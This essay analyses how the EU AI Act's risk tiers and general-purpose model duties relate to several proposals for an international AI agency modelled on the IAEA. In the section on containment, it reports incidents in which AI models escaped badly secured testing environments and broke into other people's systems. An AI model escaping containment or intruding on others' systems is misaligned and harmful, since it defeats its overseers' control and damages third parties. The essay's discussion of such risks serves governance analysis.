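# The EU's risk-based AI rules and proposals for an international AI agency: can they be reconciled?

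## The EU AI Act and the International Atomic Energy Agency in outline

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is risk-based, meaning that a company's duties become stricter as the risk from its system, or from how people use it, rises. An international AI agency does not exist yet. Various proposals describe a body, set up by states, that would do for advanced AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. It might set standards, check that states or companies keep to them, share information about dangers, or coordinate a response when something goes wrong.

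On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The following month the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, signed a call to explore an international institution for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Whether the EU can sensibly enforce the Act while asking for such an institution depends on the details of each, and the two differ more than their shared vocabulary of standards, inspections and risk would suggest.

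### A product-safety law for AI

The AI Act is modelled on EU rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which follow a common template called the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers set out essential requirements in general terms, such as that a lift must not let its passengers fall. Standards organisations then write the engineering detail into harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows one of these standards, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirement. Before selling the product, the manufacturer must show that it complies, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. It can do this alone for some products but must bring in an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, for others. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it in every EU country. National market surveillance authorities check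 products afterwards and can order them off the market.

The AI Act reuses almost all of this machinery. It provides for harmonised standards, notified bodies, declarations of conformity and a digital CE mark for software, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up, consolidated text of the law as it has stood since July 2026.

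The AI Act's purpose comes from the same tradition. Article 1 first lists the aims to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, then adds a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The market comes first because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can circulate. Without the Act, each of the 27 member states might have written its own AI law, and a system allowed in one country could have been unlawful in another.

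Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company first makes a system or model available in the EU, which the Act calls "placing on the market". Article 2 covers providers wherever they are based, including companies whose only link with the EU is that someone there uses their system's output. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers therefore has to comply, so the law has effects far outside the EU. The same article excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market.

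AI does not fit the template perfectly. The AI Act treats harm to fundamental rights as a risk alongside physical injury, but while an engineer can measure the force on a lift's brakes, there is no unit for an acceptable amount of discrimination in hiring. Product law also starts from an intended purpose, and a model that writes poems, computer code and medical advice has no single purpose. Lawmakers caught up with this problem as the Act developed. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021, but the Council, which represents the governments, and the European Parliament reached a compromise only in December 2023, and the law was adopted in June 2024. The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations,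 which were half over when ChatGPT appeared.

### Four tiers of risk

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act contains a list of bans, a category of high-risk systems and a few transparency duties, and leaves everything else largely unregulated. The Commission usually presents these rules as a pyramid with four tiers (prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk), although lawmakers did not draft them as a four-step scale.

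The top tier consists of practices that Article 5 bans outright. These include building a facial-recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, certain kinds of social scoring, and software that infers people's emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Unusually for this tier, they are drafted so that a provider breaks the law if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable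 safeguards. An ordinary image generator with poor filters can therefore fall into the same legal category as a purpose-built "nudifier" app.

High-risk systems are lawful if they meet certain conditions, and a system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A program that filters job applications is a typical example. The second is to act as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already requires an outside assessment by law. A provider may exempt an Annex III system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile individuals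 cannot be exempted.

What the high-risk label costs a company is easiest to see from the hiring program. Its provider, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, has to:

- run a risk management process throughout the system's life, and reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable";
- use training and testing data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases in them;
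- draw up technical documentation, and design the system to log its own operation automatically;
- give employers clear instructions, and make it possible for a person to override or stop the system;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- maintain a quality management system, pass a conformity assessment before sale, register the product, and correct or withdraw it if it turns out not to comply.

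The law sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable", so much of its practical content will come from whoever writes the standards. The conformity assessment is mostly a self-assessment. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are at present the only Annex III systems that involve notified bodies. The provider of the hiring program checks its own work and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

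The limited-risk tier requires companies and professional users to be open with the public about their use of AI. A company that offers a customer-service chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for satire and fiction.

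A spam filter is the standard example of a minimal-risk system, and its maker has almost no obligations under the AI Act. The exception is Article 4, which requires every provider and deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the amended article no longer requires them to guarantee any particular level.

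### The separate layer for general-purpose models

The four tiers sort systems largely by what people use them for. That cannot work for a model whose maker does not know what customers will build with it, so the AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a start-up builds the hiring program on another company's language model, the start-up must meet the high-risk requirements and the model's provider must follow the rules for general-purpose models.

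Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

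Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The definition ties it to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the category is meant to move with the frontier. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation, a compute threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model qualifies, or once it knows that it will. Article 55 then adds four duties:

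- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

This part of the AI Act comes closest to what people want from an international agency. It covers the same few companies, addresses many of the same fears, and applies regardless of what the AI is intended for.

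National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, acting through its AI Office. The office is not a separate agency, and under Article 3 any reference to it means the Commission. The Digital Omnibus extended the office's remit to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so that a developer's chatbot and the model underneath it have one supervisor. It also added AI built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, the EU gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to inspect business premises inside the EU. National authorities keep the lead in some fields. According to the law firm Cooley, these include law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

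The EU itself has not settled whether a part of the Commission is the right body for this work. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 on whether the EU needs a dedicated agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved several of the start dates.

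| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the original prohibitions, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; machine-readable marking for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
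| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The official explanation for the delay is that the standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were not ready. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, the European Union argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification, and that the amendments preserve the intended level of protection. The claim about costs is plausible, since a presumption of conformity is of little use until the standard behind it exists. The claim about protection is harder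 to accept in full. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and later units of the same type and model share the exemption. A provider that launches a hiring program in the autumn of 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. Every month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

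Some of the amendments also narrow the high-risk category. AI that only assists users or optimises a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has joined cars and aircraft in the group of products whose AI requirements will come through the law on each product instead of directly through the AI Act. Smaller companies also get simplified paperwork.

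None of this changed the duties for general-purpose models. Their providers have had obligations since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. The part of the AI Act that overlaps with the proposals for an international agency therefore already applies, even though the high-risk tier, the Act's best-known part, does not yet.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

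In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations General Assembly as an agency to which the nuclear powers would hand over fissile material for peaceful use around the world. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957. Little came of the plan to pool nuclear fuel, but the bargain behind it survived. States would get help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and in return would accept checks that they were not using that help to make weapons.

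The Statute therefore gives the agency both promotion and control. The agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and also to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. One objection is that a body that promotes an industry may regulate it too leniently, and the United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s largely for that reason. The argument for combining the two is that promotion gave states without nuclear technology a reason to join. Article 1 of the AI Act has a milder version of the same tension, since it aims both to encourage uptake of AI and to protect the public.

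The IAEA has about 180 member states. All of them sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, approves the budget and elects part of the Board of Governors. The Board, with 35 states, takes most of the important decisions, including whether a country has broken its safeguards obligations. Its composition is a compromise between treating states equally and giving powerful ones more influence. The General Conference elects 22 of the members. The outgoing Board designates the other 13, giving priority to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so in practice the major nuclear powers always have seats. A Director General runs the secretariat, which employs the inspectors. The agency is independent but part of the UN system, and the Board can report a violation to the Security Council.

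People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" are often thinking of only one of the agency's two main regulatory functions, and the two work very differently.

Safeguards are a system of declarations, accounting, monitoring and inspection for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Because the state being checked may be lying, safeguards rest on binding agreements, and the agency sends its own inspectors to the sites. Most of these agreements exist because a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have no such obligation and accept inspections only at facilities they offer.

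Safety standards deal with the risk of accidents and cover matters such as reactor design, operator training and waste storage. Here the agency assumes that the state also wants to avoid accidents. Its standards do not bind member states, except in operations that the IAEA assists. Governments adopt them into national law as far as they wish, and national regulators license the plants. The agency sends expert reviewers to countries that invite them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states negotiated a Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which they review each other's safety reports, but it did not create inspectors or penalties.

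The AI Act matches neither function. It resembles the safety standards in subject, because it covers what a company's product may do by mistake or through misuse, not a government's secret programme. But it has much more legal force than the standards, since it binds companies directly and a public authority can fine them. An international agency on the safety model would be weaker than existing EU law. One on the safeguards model would check on states, which the EU has never tried to do through the AI Act.

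### Three meanings of "reconcile"

Whether the two approaches can be reconciled is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Legal compatibility means that a company, a member state or the EU itself could comply with the AI Act and the agency's rules at the same time. The two could conflict over confidentiality, for example. Articles 53 and 55 require confidential treatment of what providers disclose about their models, including trade secrets. If a treaty obliged the EU to pass this information to international inspectors, officials could face conflicting duties until lawmakers wrote an exception. Careful drafting can usually resolve such conflicts.

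Having complementary functions is a more demanding test than coexisting lawfully. Two legally compatible bodies can still duplicate work, for example by requiring a developer to report the same incident twice, in two formats and under two definitions. They complement each other if each does something the other cannot. An international agency could do this by learning about dangerous models before any company offers them in Europe, which EU law largely does not provide for. If the agency only published general advice on testing, it would add little to duties that already bind the same companies.

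Political acceptance means that the states concerned would join, stay and let the agency do its work. The IAEA existed for more than a decade before safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear material became a general obligation, and the states with the most dangerous programmes kept themselves largely exempt. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and either government could still reject a design that is lawful and useful from the EU's point of view. The three tests can also conflict, because governments may be most willing to accept an agency that has too little power to add anything to the AI Act.

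## What the proposed international agencies would do

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often have different institutions in mind. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues called for "something like an IAEA" that could inspect AI developers and limit what they release. In February 2026 he used nearly the same words for a body that would coordinate governments and react quickly. Other writers have used the same comparison to propose an EU-led licensing scheme or a treaty organisation with its own technology fund.

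An international AI agency could assess the science of AI, set standards, verify compliance, collect incident reports, convene states in a crisis, run joint AI development, or license and prohibit models. Most proposals combine several of these tasks. How any of them would fit with the AI Act depends on whom the agency could bind and what powers it would have.

### OpenAI's proposals, 2023 to 2026

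OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is about AI systems far more capable than any that exist today. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority to oversee every development effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy a system, and set how securely they must guard it. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable.

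The IAEA makes agreements with states and cannot tell an electricity company whether to switch on a reactor. The authority OpenAI proposed would deal directly with AI developers, so it looks more like the EU's AI Office than the IAEA, but with worldwide reach and the right to block releases.

The same proposal also includes two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbs many of the existing efforts, or the parties could agree to limit how much frontier AI capabilities grow each year, backed by the new authority. The AI Act has no counterpart to either, since it regulates what companies put on the market, not how fast they develop it.

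OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. That would leave the EU's rules on discrimination and transparency unaffected. OpenAI also wanted to spare models well below the agency's threshold from burdens like licences and audits, which fits less well with a law that requires a conformity assessment for a modest hiring program. But a treaty could adopt that threshold for its own purposes without changing the EU's rules for systems below it. OpenAI also suggested that companies could first adopt the future agency's requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models can be seen as an early step in that process rather than a competing system.

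Earlier that month, Altman had also called for a new agency to license the development of large-scale models, Quartz reported. Licences have not featured in his later proposals. In Delhi in February 2026, he said the world may need something like the IAEA "for international coordination of AI", able to respond rapidly as circumstances change, according to the Independent on Saturday (2026). In May, OpenAI backed a global body under US leadership with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists the body's tasks as safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy on high-risk deployments.

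In June Altman took a version of the idea to the G7 summit in Évian. Hemmadi (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane described it to reporters as a forum or organisation where countries could set standards together. On 2 July, in the *Financial Times*, Altman called for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) welcomed the forum but objected that Altman had left out the United Nations.

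Over three years, the proposal changed from a body that could stop a company's release to a forum where governments talk and agree on benchmarks. A sceptic might link this change to the growth of the company making the proposal, which became much larger over the same period. A more charitable explanation is that a forum can be set up within a year, while an inspectorate cannot. The proposed membership has also varied. The May plan included China, but after the June summit Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, spoke of aligning standards "between the democracies". The later versions would give the EU less to object to than the 2023 one, but they would also add less to what the EU can already do.

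### Scientific assessment and the existing UN bodies

A body that only assesses the science reviews the evidence and publishes its findings. It cannot bind anyone, so it can only exert influence through those findings. Scientific assessment is the only function that international institutions already perform for AI.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, China and the United States' European allies. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio (2026) notes that neither the panel nor the report endorses a particular regulatory approach. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.

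At the same time, the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where every government has a seat and companies and civil society can take part. Its first session opened in Geneva in July 2026, with the panel's preliminary report on the agenda. The need for it is real. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, argues that national efforts are multiplying with little coordination, and that incompatible regulatory models are raising uncertainty and eroding trust. But governments can only compare their rules at the Dialogue, which has no power to make them change any.

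In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended the panel, the dialogue and a small office inside the UN secretariat, but not an agency. Its members thought that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Both supporters and opponents of an agency can therefore cite the report. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres requested a framework for AI risk, but he cannot oblige a state or a company to follow one.

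### Standards and testing before release

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall took part in the advisory body's work and now think it is time for an agency. Their proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. It would also give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks and help them build up their own regulators. They say it would not be a world government for AI, "nor would it license every model".

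A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could start the agencies' work without waiting for a universal treaty. It could draw on the existing network of national AI institutes, which is already developing shared measurement methods. The United States and China would eventually have to join, but the proposal is to start without waiting for either.

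This agency resembles the IAEA's safety work rather than its safeguards work. Governments would choose how far to adopt its standards, and national regulators would enforce them. Countries with no regulator capable of examining a frontier model, which Chesterman and Hall think is most countries, would gain the most. The EU has such a regulator, so it would gain mainly from having more foreign counterparts to work with. But if the agency's tests differed from the EU's, developers would have to run both.

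Canada's government is asking for a Technology Stability Board. When Altman described his forum in Évian, Prime Minister Mark Carney, who used to run the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, compared it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), according to Lehane's account in Hemmadi. The FSB (2026) says it coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, and develops and promotes effective financial policies. It has no legal power over banks. Governments carry out its recommendations because they have agreed to and because the other members will notice if they don't.

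On 22 September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that he had discussed the board with his G7 counterparts and that it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This is a bigger job than that of the FSB, which does not examine banks' products. The comparison with the FSB holds if national institutes do the testing and the board coordinates them. A board with its own testers would need access to unreleased models, which companies would have to grant by agreement or under a country's law. The board was still only a proposal on 3 December, when Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Solomon thought something had to be in place very quickly.

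Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also took his model from finance, but chose a body with stronger enforcement powers. His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA gets its power from US law, which requires most securities firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and they can lose their livelihood if it expels them. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body, funded by AI companies, that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. It would also write the risk benchmarks that it tests against (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

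A national body needs no treaty, and most of the leading developers outside China are American, so Hassabis's plan could cover much of frontier AI development sooner than any agency with 100 members. But the companies would fund their own examiner, and other countries would have no vote on what counts as safe. The body's approval would also have no standing under the AI Act, so a developer that passed the American test would still need a separate evaluation for the EU unless the AI Office chose to rely on the same evidence. The AI Act contains nothing like the slowdown power. The Commission can act against a particular model but cannot slow a whole industry.

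### Containment and incident reports

On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. Developers would at first isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight. The letter follows a series of incidents in which models escaped badly secured testing environments and broke into other people's systems.

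The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism. But the scientists' own proposal also relies on voluntary compliance at first. They asked organisations that develop or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work out more formal arrangements, and the proposed body would not be legally binding on anyone until those were in place.

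Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. He may be right, but that is an odd reason to oppose a registry. Aviation authorities collect accident reports because most accidents are engineering failures that others could repeat.

Supporters of a new body face a more awkward objection from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Her claim has some basis in Article 55, which obliges providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the article's cybersecurity duty is mostly about protecting models from intruders, and the scientists are worried about models escaping. The incident reports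 go to the AI Office and national authorities in Europe, so a laboratory in Seoul or San Francisco learns nothing from them. A shared registry would fill that gap, though a badly designed one would just make developers file the same report twice.

### Licences and bans

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, the legal scholar Judit Bayer (2026) proposes an organisation with the EU in the lead. Its mandate would be deliberately narrow, limited to catastrophes from highly autonomous AI and from rogue use of frontier systems. She reasons that states with different values can still agree that they don't want a catastrophe. States, industry, researchers and civil society would have equal representation, so governments would share control with the companies under supervision. She warns that the organisation could be captured, and proposes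 institutional checks, transparency and civil society oversight to guard against this.

Bayer's most original idea concerns enforcement. Most businesses reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. Bayer would require a licence for access to these APIs. She also explores giving them a special internet domain, ".aiapi", with the backing of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system. A developer that lost its licence would presumably lose its address there too. The attraction is that her proposed organisation would control a technical bottleneck and would not need to coerce states.

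The bottleneck is probably not narrow enough. A model can answer requests from any web address, so the special domain matters only if governments or cloud companies block traffic from everywhere else, which would reintroduce coercion. Models whose weights anyone can download need no API, and neither does a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally. Still, a licence for API access would go beyond the AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission about their most capable models but does not require them to wait for its permission. Other designs would apply to states instead of companies. Under jurisdictional certification, for example, an international body would certify a country's regulatory system.

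A ban is simpler than a licence and may not need an agency. More than 200 experts and former politicians have asked for international "red lines" that would prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, such as developing chemical weapons or replicating without human intervention. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggest that nations draft the lines, scientists publish standards that others can use to check them, global forums endorse them by the end of 2026, and a binding treaty eventually follow. The treaty would bind states, which would then have to legislate for their companies.

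Nearly all the red lines in Article 5 of the AI Act prohibit things that people do with AI, such as scraping faces to build a database, whereas a ban on self-replication would apply to what the model does. The EU's closest equivalents are the two bans on illegal images from July 2026, because whether they apply can depend on what a system foreseeably produces.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

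Only one of these proposals has become a signed treaty. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 34. States normally have to ratify a treaty of this kind before it binds them.

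The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Its declared purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Chinese President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. These aims do not include inspections, audits or penalties. WAICO therefore appears to follow the IAEA in promoting access to a technology, but so far without the safeguards that the IAEA attaches to it.

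In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, describes what WAICO would need in order to regulate, not what its signed agreement contains. Huang proposes a framework convention to which states add protocols as they come to agree on more. WAICO could then make binding standards for high-risk applications, including rules on safety testing and conformity assessment, and monitor whether members comply. Huang also borrows a milder mechanism from civil aviation. Under the Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an international standard must report the difference to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which issues the standards. Most states end up following the standards, even though there are no sanctions for departing from them.

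The same design also allows for joint development. Huang points to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where governments share the cost of machines that none of them could afford alone, and suggests a shared pool of computing power and a common facility for evaluating frontier models. A fund would pay for technology transfer to poorer countries. Some of its vocabulary is very close to the EU's, and Huang cites the AI Act as a sign that credible regulation may require binding duties and enforcement. An organisation like this could clash with EU law over the content of its standards, which is much less likely with the one that the 34 states signed up to.

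### The September 2026 call, point by point

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which von der Leyen signed on 21 September 2026, is shorter and vaguer than most of these proposals, but heads of government support it. It contains three requests, each addressed to a different audience.

The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company can drop a duty it imposes on itself, so making testing mandatory takes legislation. The EU has legislated in part, through the evaluation duty in Article 55. But the article does not require an outsider for every evaluation, so the signatories ask for more independence than the text of the Act requires.

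Under the call, governments and regional organisations should also develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The EU has the most to offer of any regional organisation on standards and reporting, and this is the part of the call where it has a role in its own right. EU law already contains most of the substance of these measures, but the EU does not yet share it, either by passing incident reports to governments elsewhere or by lending its evaluators to countries that have none.

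The third request, the one that made the news, is for UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international ...". The institution should be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (limits defined by what a model can do). Agreeing to "explore creating" an institution doesn't commit states to a treaty, a budget or even a negotiation, so a government could keep its promise by setting up a working group and concluding that the idea is premature.

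"Enable verification" is also weaker than it may sound, because an institution could do this by publishing test methods or training national inspectors, without entering a data centre itself. The signatories do not mention licences, penalties, joint development or the IAEA. This institution would have about half the tasks of the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 and none of its explicit powers over developers.

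The newest element is the power to call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Nuclear law has a rough parallel in a 1986 convention, negotiated after Chernobyl, that obliges states to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. An accident of that size is hard to miss, but a model that has crossed a capability threshold looks like any other from outside, and its developer will normally be the first to know. The power to convene states is therefore of little use unless someone has a duty to tell the institution. The European Commission is one of the few public bodies in the world that could do so, because providers must notify it of models with systemic risk, but it would need a legal basis for passing the information on.

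This last request does not mention regional organisations. The EU is an observer at the United Nations, not a member state, so von der Leyen endorsed a request that, as worded, is addressed to the EU's 27 members and the other states in the General Assembly. The omission may not have been deliberate, but it leaves open whether the EU would have a seat in the institution itself, even though the call gives it a clear part in standards and incident reporting.

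### The proposals set against the AI Act

In the table below, a proposal duplicates the AI Act if a developer would have to do much the same work for both. It supplements the Act if the proposed agency would do useful work that EU law does not provide for, such as informing or helping other governments. It exceeds the Act if the agency would have a power that the Act gives to no one. Several proposals fit more than one category, usually because they would repeat EU duties for models on the European market and also cover models that the EU cannot regulate.

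| Function | Proposals | Whom the body would bind, and how | Relation to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Scientific Panel; *International AI Safety Report*; Chesterman and Hall | Nobody; it publishes findings | Supplements |
| Standard-setting | Chesterman and Hall; OpenAI's 2026 forum; Canada's board; the September call | Governments, by recommendation or political agreement | Duplicates for models on the EU market; supplements elsewhere |
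| Testing before release | Canada's board; Hassabis's US-led body | Developers, if national law or an agreement requires them to take part | Duplicates the evaluation; exceeds if a release has to wait for approval |
| Verification | OpenAI in 2023; the September call ("enable") | OpenAI: developers above a threshold, through inspections and audits. The call: not specified | OpenAI's version exceeds; the call's supplements |
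| Incident reporting | The 400 scientists; Chesterman and Hall; the September call | Developers, once governments legislate | Duplicates the report; supplements by sharing it |
| Convening states | The September call; perhaps Altman in February 2026 | States, which would meet and consult | Supplements |
| Joint development | OpenAI in 2023; Huang's design for WAICO | The states and developers that join | Exceeds |
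| Licensing and limits on pace | OpenAI in 2023; Bayer; Hassabis's slowdown power | Developers, through control over release, access or speed | Exceeds |
| Prohibition | The "red lines" letter | States, by treaty | Supplements Article 5 on uses; exceeds it on model behaviour |
| Access to technology | WAICO as signed; Chesterman and Hall | Member states, through cooperation | Supplements |

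## Which risks, systems and stages of development each covers

The AI Office and an international agency could both test models but rarely the same ones, for instance if the agency tested unreleased models and the office tested those already on sale in Europe. How much their work overlaps depends on which harms each body tries to prevent, what it regulates, at what stage of a model's life its rules begin to apply, and which sectors it exempts.

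### Harms, objects and excluded sectors

Most of the AI Act deals with harm to particular people, such as an applicant rejected by a biased program or a patient injured by a faulty device. The proposals for an agency mostly deal with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Apart from Huang's design for WAICO, hardly any would have an international body check a hiring program for bias.

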